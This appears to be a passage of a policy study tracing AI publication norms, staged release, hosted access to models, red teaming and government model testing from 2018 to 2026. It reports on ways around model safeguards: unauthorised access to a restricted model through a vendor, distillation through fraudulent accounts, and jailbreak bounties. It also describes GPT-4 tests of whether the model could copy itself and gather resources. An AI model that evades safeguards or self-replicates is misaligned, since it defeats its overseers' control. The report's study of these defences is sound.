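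Miles Brundage, who joined OpenAI after the 2018 report and left in 2024, rejected this account. He replied that "none of it" depended on expecting a leap, and that the company had released GPT-2 in stages, sharing lessons along the way (Nolan 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). He worried that the new account would shift the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

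The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage. The dangers OpenAI listed at the time were spam, impersonation and fake news, none of which requires a sudden leap to general intelligence. But Clark's remark about historical examples began with the prospect of building general intelligence, so practising for something more powerful was clearly part of the motive too.

Clark has become more cautious about acting on forecasts. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quotes his view that people who predict AI risks may be right about what will happen but have "a poor record" on when, at what scale and how severely. Willison noted that training a GPT-2-class model cost around $20 by then, though that price was probably for the smallest size. In a longer extract in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark still endorsed the original announcement's suggestion that governments systematically measure AI capabilities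 and their effects on society.

### From an experiment to a norm

For a few months, OpenAI's example seemed likely to spread. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) listed several organisations that had followed it. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, limited the release of a chatbot. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the largest version of Grover, a model for generating and detecting fake news, partly because of OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs published only a small version of its text generator.

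OpenAI then took the subject to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, academics and campaigners. Its project page, *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*, lists several ways to delay publication. Researchers can wait until safeguards are ready, publish weaker versions first, wait for an outside event such as a rival's announcement, or set a date in advance for publishing or reconsidering.

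The page also explains why AI researchers could not simply copy the habits of computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in Microsoft's software can tell Microsoft, which repairs it before the flaw becomes public. But convincing fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, which no company can patch, so a researcher who discovers how to make it has nobody comparable to tell. Without a repair to wait for, it is much less clear when a delay should end.

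After two years of meetings, the project produced Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), a white paper with six recommendations:

- Researchers should report more about their work, including its possible consequences and the computing power it used.
- They should make discussion of those consequences normal.
- Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier in a project.
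- They should commend researchers who identify harmful ones.
- Conferences and journals should consider in peer review how well authors have dealt with consequences.
- They should also set up a separate review process for risky papers.

None of the six asks anyone to withhold a result. The separate review could lead a conference to reject a paper, but the researchers could still post it online. In three years the emphasis had moved from deciding how much to publish to writing about possible consequences, which was easier to agree on. The Partnership on AI had found that some researchers considered consequences outside their job, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. It also found that even those who shared the goal disagreed about how to weigh openness against possible harm.

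### Impact statements

NeurIPS, one of the most important machine learning conferences, had already made such writing compulsory. In 2020 it required authors to add a statement on the "broader impact" of their work, both good and bad. The statement covered bias, accidents and environmental harm as well as misuse.

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos analysed a sample of 300 statements from about 1,900 accepted papers. They found that authors discussed privacy, bias, jobs and the environment, but differed widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. The study was a qualitative analysis of themes, so it does not show what share of authors had thought seriously about misuse or whether any of them published less as a result.

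For its 2021 conference, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that also covers reproducibility and research ethics. In recent editions, including 2025, the organisers have rejected, without review, papers that lack the checklist. Its questions include whether the paper discusses possible harms to society and whether the authors describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Authors can answer "no" or "not applicable" with a short justification, and a "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection.

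ICML, another leading conference, requires an impact statement but supplies a standard sentence for authors who have nothing particular to report. In it, they say that their work has many potential consequences for society, none of which they feel they must highlight. Pasting in the sentence satisfies the rule, much as the Department of Energy's "None" satisfied the 2019 executive order. The main language-processing conferences have authors state on a checklist whether they discussed the risks of their work.

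The House of Lords committee had wanted to intervene earlier, when researchers apply for money. The closest match is an AI grant programme at Stanford University, which in 2020 began withholding funds until applicants had described their project's risks to society and agreed with a panel of academics on ways to reduce them. Dual use was among the problems that the panel raised most often. In a survey by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who ran the scheme, 58% of the researchers felt that it had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The survey is still better evidence of changed behaviour than anything available for conference statements, probably because researchers can still alter a project that they have not started. Britain's main public funder of engineering and computing research asks applicants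 about ethics and "responsible innovation" in general, an approach it adopted years before the committee reported. It does not require a plan against misuse for every AI grant.

Companies have stricter procedures, but these apply to models rather than research. By 2026 the leading laboratories were testing new models for dangerous capabilities before release, under policies they had written themselves. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish such policies and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. Neither the law nor the policies generally require a company to assess a research paper or a new training method for misuse, so each laboratory decides whether to do so.

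### Secrecy for commercial reasons

Critics of the large AI companies often argue that they now publish less to protect their business and cite misuse as a pretext. Crootof, who had co-written the 2018 report, and the Partnership on AI had both anticipated this. Crootof's answer, close to that of Brundage and colleagues, was that a company can keep a method secret and still explain what the system does and why it is withholding the rest. Others can then criticise reasons that are not credible.

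When OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and design, the hardware, the training data and the training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but didn't say which details were dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told *The Verge* that competition was the more important reason at the time. His statement is fairly strong evidence that it was, since a company that wanted to look responsible would have good reason to name safety first.

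The choice of which details to withhold also suggests a commercial motive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, so the details would have been useless to a fraudster. A rival company could have used them at once. A hostile government could have too, so the safety argument has some merit, but it applies to far fewer people than the fears about GPT-2 did.

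Google DeepMind did something similar. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that the company had tightened its review of papers and could hold back "strategic" work on generative AI for six months. Current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company wanted to keep an advantage over competitors. The evidence comes mainly from unnamed staff, who may have resented delays to their own papers.

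The opposite happened with voice imitation. In June 2023 Meta published a paper on Voicebox, a program that could copy a voice from a two-second recording, but withheld the model and code because of the risk of misuse. Meta was giving away the parameters of its language models around the same time, so a general wish for secrecy doesn't explain the decision well. It followed almost exactly the procedure Brundage and colleagues had described, for the capability they had used as an example. But by then other companies were selling voice cloning to the public.

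The critics' claim is therefore right about how leading American companies train their most valuable models, but too broad for the industry as a whole. Fear of misuse still affects who can use a finished model, as in the limited releases of 2026. Some companies also publish a great deal, and openness can be the better commercial strategy for a company trying to catch up. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained R1 and let anyone download the model.

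### Adoption and influence

Pre-publication risk assessment has been partly adopted. Leading companies assess many models before release, but the field has no shared procedure for deciding how much of a research result to publish, and much of the withholding is done for other reasons. Stating harms has also been partly adopted, since large conferences ask for it but accept answers with very little substance. The House of Lords committee's condition on funding has been partly adopted too, through Stanford's scheme and weaker rules elsewhere.

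Staged release in its original sense has not become standard practice. Companies that let people download their models usually publish each one in full on the first day. The term's meaning has also changed, and *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes it for becoming vaguer since GPT-2.

The evidence of influence is unusually good for GPT-2. Brundage, Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2018 report and OpenAI's announcement of the model a year later. Peter Eckersley, who also co-wrote the report, was director of research at the Partnership on AI when it began its work on publication, and the partnership's white paper cites the report. But Clark and Amodei already worked at OpenAI when they helped to write the report, so the company might have withheld GPT-2 even without the report. The report and the decision may both have come from opinions that the same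 few people already held.

The link between the 2018 report and impact statements is weaker. Brundage and colleagues asked what role ethical statements should play in AI research, but not whether conferences should require one with every paper. A month after the report, in March 2018, a group of computer scientists led by Brent Hecht came much closer to proposing this when they called on peer reviewers to insist that authors discuss negative effects. Allan Dafoe, who had worked on the 2018 report, helped write a guide for NeurIPS authors in 2020, but the conference had already announced that it would require impact statements.

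## Giving access to models without giving them away

Withholding a model also keeps it from people who would use it well. Brundage and colleagues described a compromise they called central access licensing. Users send requests to a model in the provider's data centres and receive its answers, but never get the code or the trained parameters (weights).

The provider can then restrict how fast each customer uses the model, which hampers attacks that depend on volume, such as automated spear phishing. It can forbid malicious use in its terms and conditions and take offenders to court. It can also make bulk use expensive. Brundage and colleagues compared this to an old proposal to make spam unprofitable by requiring a small computation for every email, though they also cited a critique of it. In 2018, companies were already selling access to simpler services, such as image recognition.

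Central access differs from staged release mainly in that the provider can widen access and later narrow it again. After the last stage of GPT-2's release, anyone could keep the full model for good. The 2018 report also proposed selective sharing, in which especially hazardous capabilities, such as automated hacking, would be shared only within a group of organisations that met certain conditions. Members might need established security routines, or have to accept random inspections by other members or an outside agency. If the group concluded that wider distribution was harmless, it would publish the capability. A company can combine the two methods by giving central access only to selected organisations.

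Brundage and colleagues saw several weaknesses in central access. A customer might collect enough answers to build an imitation of the model. Competitors might develop the same capability themselves if the technology gap was too narrow. Honest researchers could not examine the underlying technology. A few companies would also hold a great deal of power, which they or their employees could abuse, for example by hiding a backdoor in a model. Some workshop participants considered this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI, but Brundage and colleagues treated it as largely outside their scope.

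Copying a model through its answers, now called distillation, has since become common. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its Claude models to train their own models. Distillation passes on some of a model's abilities without making an exact copy, and outsiders cannot tell how much it helped these companies.

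### From GPT-3 to identity checks

In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and get text back. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the model itself. The first was that sales would help pay for its research. The second was that smaller businesses could not afford to run such a large model themselves. The third concerned misuse. OpenAI could adjust access to the API if an application turned out to be harmful, which it could not do with a published model.

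The early controls were strict. Customers had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed each product before it went live, asking who would use it and how the customer would deal with misuse. It was most wary of products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. It also threatened to cut off anyone who used GPT-3 for harassment, spam, radicalisation or "astroturfing" (faking grassroots support). Tens of thousands of people applied to a separate programme for academics, but OpenAI admitted very few at first and gave priority to work on fairness and representation. This left honest researchers waiting for access, a problem similar to one raised in the 2018 report.

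Individual reviews were impractical with mass use. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in November 2021 and a year later launched ChatGPT, almost exactly the kind of open-ended product it had worried about. The company now relied more on monitoring how customers used its models than on vetting them beforehand.

Meanwhile, the idea acquired a broader name from Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022), which argued that developers should treat AI software as a tool people can use at arm's length, as well as information to share. Developers have to restrict what users can do and stop them from removing the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. The second task is much easier when the software runs on the developer's computers, so Shevlane favoured cloud services over programs that users install.

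Central access also allows a provider to investigate suspicious customers and close their accounts. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed the accounts of hackers linked to four governments. OpenAI has published misuse reports ever since, and by October 2025 it said it had disrupted more than 40 networks. Anthropic and Google publish similar reports. These are among the best public records of how people misuse advanced models, but each company chooses which cases to describe and can include only those it noticed. Such reporting can still correct earlier guesses about misuse. For example, after two years of running its API, OpenAI reported that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most.

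By 2026 companies were vetting customers again, this time before giving them access to particular dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber gives approved security specialists more help with hacking-related work than ordinary users get. Approval is not automatic, and according to OpenAI, applicants may have to verify their identity and describe their organisation and planned defensive work.

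### The limited releases of 2026

Anthropic went further on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview without offering it to the public. The company said the model had already found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to prepare before such abilities spread.

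Anthropic offered the model through Project Glasswing. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They used the model remotely for defensive security work and did not receive a copy. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but promised up to $100 million in free usage.

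On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements to use the model. This resembles the selective sharing that Brundage and colleagues had imagined, but they had proposed inspections by other members or an independent agency. Anthropic chose the members and set the conditions itself, without such inspections.

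A handful of people in a private online forum got around the restrictions on Mythos Preview on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through one of its outside vendors.

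On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards that block hacking and some biological questions. A less restricted version, Mythos 5, went to vetted organisations. Only a week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had strong enough safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had moved from that position to a public release. The release did not strictly contradict the earlier statement, since testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks, but a company that decides for itself when a model is safe can change its mind very fast.

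Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The company could comply only by switching both off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials seemed to have learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Whether or not the order was justified, the shutdown showed that a provider can withdraw a centrally hosted model within hours.

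By late November anyone could use Fable 5.2, while vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Access had widened in steps, as it had with GPT-2, but Anthropic never released the model itself. The company normally keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse.

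### Does central access reduce misuse?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Some people want to do harm with a model, and it would let them do more harm than they otherwise could.
2. The provider can recognise and block much of this use.
3. People whom the provider blocks cannot easily get back in.
4. They cannot download an equivalent model instead.

GPT-2 was too weak to help criminals much, but the best models of 2026 could clearly help a hacker. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has built a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to attack successfully. CAISI (2026), its American counterpart, reported that the two most reliable closed models completed the attack six and seven times in ten attempts each. The simulation has no human defenders or penalty for setting off alarms, so it probably exaggerates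 the danger to a well-protected company.

Recognising misuse is especially hard in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders both need to find holes in software. The June dispute was about this problem. Anthropic understood the government's example to be little more than a request to read some code and fix its flaws, a kind of request defenders make every day. No tester had found a general method for breaking Fable's safeguards, but the company expected somebody to find one eventually. Meanwhile, many legitimate users complained that the safeguards blocked too much. The provider can therefore stop much misuse, but in doing so it hinders some honest customers.

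Keeping people out is also difficult. Someone who loses an account can open another under a false name, and the distillation campaigns apparently did so on a huge scale. Identity checks make it harder to return, but they would not have stopped the forum users who reportedly got in through a vendor.

The weakest premise is that nobody can download an equivalent model. Several groups have measured how many months open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects the research group's estimates for AI in general, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the group's figure for hacking. The latest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

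| Measured by | Date | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | January–September 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI | December 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | About 5 months |

(The last figure counts from the release of Mythos 5 in June to the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.)

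The choice of test affects these results. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. The figure from private tests may be more accurate, because developers can train their models, deliberately or not, on material from public tests.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In July 2026 CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. However, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to exploit the flaws.

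Moonshot soon caught up with the June models. Its next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three of AISI's new simulated networks, although neither model completed the hardest one. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that the company had removed hacking data before publishing the weights. If so, the model was still very capable at hacking. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and Moonshot had one in slightly under six.

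The fourth premise is therefore false as a permanent claim, but roughly true for about half a year after each advance. How much that half-year helps depends on how defenders use it. Someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro in November can't exploit a flaw that Glasswing's partners repaired in May if the target has installed the repair. But Anthropic's partners could find flaws faster than people could check and repair them. Repairs can also help attackers. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could use published fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks before users received the update. It did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

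Much less is known about who uses open-weight models for harm. Criminals advertised a fraud-writing chatbot called WormGPT in 2023, reportedly built on a model from EleutherAI, and people who make sexual abuse images of children have used downloadable image generators. Developers never see what people ask a downloaded copy, so nobody can compile misuse reports for these models like the ones from OpenAI or Anthropic. Counting published cases would therefore understate the share of misuse that involves open weights, perhaps by a lot.

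### The case for open weights

Open weights have benefits that a hosted service cannot fully match. Users can keep confidential data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and pay only for computing. AISI, which also emphasises the risks, points out that nobody can change or withdraw an open model that people already depend on, and that some safety research is impossible without the weights.

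The June order showed the danger of withdrawing access. A foreign power company that had just started using Fable 5 to protect its systems would have lost it in an evening, because of a letter from a government it had no say in choosing. Central access gives the power to cut off users to the provider and to whichever state has authority over it. Brundage and colleagues' worry about concentrated power is therefore one of the best arguments for publishing weights.

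Defenders of open models also dispute that closed ones make the world more secure. By June, Project Glasswing had about 200 members, but Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced security tools. Everyone else had to wait, whereas anyone can use an open model. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic, replies in the same article that attackers adapt faster, since a ransomware gang, unlike a hospital, can change tactics in a week.

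If somebody else will publish an equivalent model in half a year, an American company that keeps its own model closed delays misuse by only that long. After that, its decision mainly affects whose product people use. This is a strong argument against expecting much from one company's restraint. It is a weaker argument against a rule that binds every developer, but no such rule is in sight. The US Commerce Department agency that consulted the public on open weights in 2024 advised the government to monitor them but not restrict them for now. According to The Next Web, a newer voluntary White House scheme for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not cover open ones.

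The disagreement is largely about whether attackers or defenders gain more when everybody has the same tool, and nobody has measured that well. The case for openness is very strong for models that add little to what people can already download. It is much weaker for a model with a large new ability to do harm, because a developer that misjudges the danger cannot withdraw published weights as it could a hosted model.

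### Safety or revenue

Whether a company wants to sell a model or fears its misuse, it will keep the model on its own computers. OpenAI named both motives in 2020 and quoted them again in a later submission to the US government. It also found that basic safety research made its models more useful commercially, so the motives partly overlap. To separate them, one has to look for decisions where they would lead to different choices.

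One such decision is what to do with a model that is no longer dangerous. By August 2025 anyone could download models far better than GPT-3, so publishing GPT-3 would hardly have helped a criminal. OpenAI published a new open-weight model that month, gpt-oss-120b, but had still not published GPT-3. Fear of misuse doesn't explain this well, although legal worries about the training data might. OpenAI was also careful about how good its free model was. Two days later it released GPT-5 to paying customers and others. Epoch AI's index of general ability puts gpt-oss-120b at about 141 points and GPT-5 at 150, a larger difference than the improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took more than eight months.

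Companies with a tradition of openness also keep some models to themselves. Alibaba has published many of its Qwen models but kept Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus for its own service. In April 2026, Meta, which had given away its earlier language models, kept Muse Spark for its own services. These choices fit a commercial strategy of giving away weaker models and charging for the best.

Turning customers away is better evidence of concern about misuse. Anthropic could presumably have sold Mythos Preview to many more than 200 organisations. It also said that keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days had "real costs", which is plausible because some businesses insist that a provider keep none of their data. The publicity may have offset some of these losses, and free credits are also a way to win customers. But a company interested only in revenue would have little reason to block hacking and biology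 questions in Fable 5.2 while selling the same model for everything else.

Revenue therefore better explains why leading companies host their models, while safety better explains many of the restrictions they add. Internal records of what a company expected to lose by refusing customers would test this directly. So would observing what a company does when it could make more money by publishing its best model than by renting it out.

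### Central access and selective sharing in late 2026

Central access has been adopted as the normal way to offer the most capable models, and providers use nearly all the controls that Brundage and colleagues described in their 2018 report. Open-weight developers publish their models' weights instead, but the report never proposed that every model should stay closed. Selective sharing has been only partly adopted, because a few companies do it on their own terms and without the mutual or independent inspection that Brundage and colleagues had in mind.

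The report deserves little credit for central access, which was already spreading when it appeared and made commercial sense. Its influence on selective sharing is more plausible. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote it, later helped found Anthropic, and Amodei was chief executive when the company restricted Mythos Preview to defenders. No public document traces that decision to the report, and the model's abilities alone might have led other people to the same idea.

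As for effect, central access makes misuse harder and delays it, probably by about half a year for hacking.

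## Red teaming, government testing and the reporting of dangers

A company that hosts its model can block misuse only if it knows where its safeguards fail. Computer-security specialists have looked for such failures in ordinary software for decades, and in 2018 Brundage and colleagues asked AI developers to borrow their methods. Their firmest request was for red teaming, in which friendly testers attack a system, especially a critical one, to find safety problems as well as security holes.

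Brundage and colleagues were less sure what should happen when an outsider finds a flaw. In ordinary software, the finder usually gives the maker time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing. This is called coordinated disclosure. Many software companies also pay rewards, called bounties, for reports of flaws. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI needed its own procedure for confidential reports, covering inputs that fool a model as well as conventional security holes. In April 2020 Brundage and a larger group went further in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, advising developers to try bounties for safety problems and bias, and to share more information about incidents.

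Another measure was whistleblower protection, which stops employers from punishing staff who report a danger or wrongdoing. Brundage and colleagues asked what part it could play in preventing misuse. In December 2018 the AI Now Institute demanded that technology companies provide it, and that they also protect staff who organise or who refuse work on ethical grounds. The institute's co-founder Meredith Whittaker also worked at Google, where she had helped to organise a walkout in November 2018. In April 2019 she said that Google had told her to give up her work on AI ethics. Google denied that it was retaliating.

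The report called in general terms for policymakers to work with technical researchers. Some governments have gone much further and founded institutes that test AI models.

### From break-ins to dangerous abilities

The term "red team" comes from Cold War exercises in which one team played the Soviet side. Security firms later used it for hired attackers who tried to break into a client's network and then explained how they had done it. Microsoft set up a team to attack its own AI systems in 2018. This kind of work looks for defects that make a system do something its owner never intended, so that the owner can repair them.

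Language models broadened red teaming, because a model can do harm just by what it writes. In 2022 Anthropic published almost 39,000 attempts by paid workers to get harmful answers out of its models. OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside specialists to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. That August, 2,244 people at the hacker conference DEF CON tried to make models from eight developers misbehave.

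Some of GPT-4's testers examined what the model could do without safeguards, either for someone with bad intentions or by itself. One group tested whether it could gather money and computing power and copy itself to other machines, and found that it did this badly. Such tests are meant to find dangerous abilities rather than defects. For example, a model that finds security holes in a program is working properly, and its developer cannot remove that ability without also taking it away from defenders. The developer therefore has to decide who may use the model and with what safeguards. Starting in 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote policies that tie stronger safeguards to the results of these tests.

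In a thorough examination, testers now measure what the unrestricted model can do, then attack the safeguards to see whether a criminal could use those capabilities. People call either part, or both, red teaming. In 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared examples of red teaming and found that they varied greatly in purpose, method and what the testers published. A company that says it has red-teamed a model may mean an afternoon's work by its own staff or months of work by outsiders.

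Some evidence suggests that attacking safeguards to test them helps improve security. In December 2025 AISI reported that its testers had found a general way around the safeguards of every system they had tried. But between two models released six months apart, the time they needed to get biological information rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. The longer time would probably make a casual misuser give up, though an expert could still get through. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in an OpenAI agent that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

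### Red teaming in law

In July 2023 seven American companies promised the White House that they would have insiders and outsiders red-team their models. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 made part of this promise mandatory. It defined AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, and required developers of models above a computing threshold to give the Commerce Department their test results. It did not set a standard that models had to pass. The department proposed a rule for regular reports in September 2024 but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

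The European Union's duties are stronger and harder to cancel because they are set by statute. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by documented adversarial testing. They must also reduce any serious risks to society that they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

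A company can show that it complies by following a code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. The code calls for outside evaluators in many cases, but a company may do without them if it cannot find anyone qualified. That exception could become important for the newest models.

The US defence act for 2026, signed in December 2025, covers only the Pentagon's own AI. It requires a security policy against threats such as tampering, model theft and hostile inputs, and a common way of assessing the models the department uses. The Pentagon's AI is close to what Brundage and colleagues meant by critical systems, and the act's requirements are closer than the European rules to the original sense of red teaming.

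### Testing by governments

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019, no government had a dedicated team that could check how dangerous it was. Britain founded the first such team, now called AISI, in November 2023. Its staff examine new models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking and help with biological weapons. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with attracting skilled people to government for less than companies would pay them. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies, and several use AISI's free testing software.

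AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. In September 2026 the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had completed their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days, but a company can easily release a model in that time. AISI also has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate while calls for regulation grow.

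In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. Ministers have no statutory right of access to models and no power to halt a release. Companies do not have to have their safety claims independently verified, or to act if AISI's assessment is worse than their own.

The case for leaving access voluntary is that companies may show more, and sooner, to a body that cannot punish them. AISI's record until September supports this. The September episode is a strong argument for making access compulsory, though a British law would not have fully solved the problem. Parliament could forbid the sale of untested models in Britain, but it could hardly make a Californian company defy its own government. The committee notes that firms in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction,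 develop most of the best models.

On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. He was citing a letter from AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). AISI also warned in the letter that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement in 2027, and independent verification is among his principles for it.

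The American institute has been less stable. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 for access to their models before release. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025 and later CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By November it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This is a loss to outsiders, because its comparisons of open and closed models had been some of the best public evidence on what these models can do. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been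 asked to report informally to a White House office.

Intelligence agencies now have a large role in American testing. An executive order of June 2026 set up classified tests of models' hacking abilities. If a model exceeds a secret threshold, developers who choose to take part give the government up to 30 days of access before any "trusted partner" receives it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the standards.

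The White House completed the voluntary framework for these tests in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). As of September it had not published the framework, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). Keeping the test questions from developers makes sense, but it is harder to see why the rules for taking part should be secret.

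The administration has also turned to private auditors. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls in place by the end of January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. They may also struggle to do the work, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko (2026) reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

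Congress could make testing compulsory. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to give the Commerce Department's centre a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By early December, members had made three much stronger proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

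| Proposal | Who would test | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

Of the three bills, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties, and most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three has become law, so in late 2026 American testing depends on revocable orders and promises.

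### Flaws that outsiders find

The large AI developers let outside researchers confidentially report ordinary security flaws, such as one that exposes customers' data, and many pay for these reports. They have been slower to pay for ways around a model's safeguards. OpenAI excluded these from the general bounty programme it opened in April 2023 because they were not separate bugs that it could directly fix. Two years later, it offered $25,000 to the first person who could defeat one model's safeguards against biological misuse with a single general method. Applicants needed OpenAI's approval and had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has run similar contests. In 2023, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a bounty programme for AI models.

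Researchers have also followed the disclosure customs of computer security without waiting for special rules for AI. In 2023 a team mostly from Google DeepMind found that ChatGPT would sometimes reproduce pieces of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI in August and published their findings at the end of November, after the usual 90-day wait.

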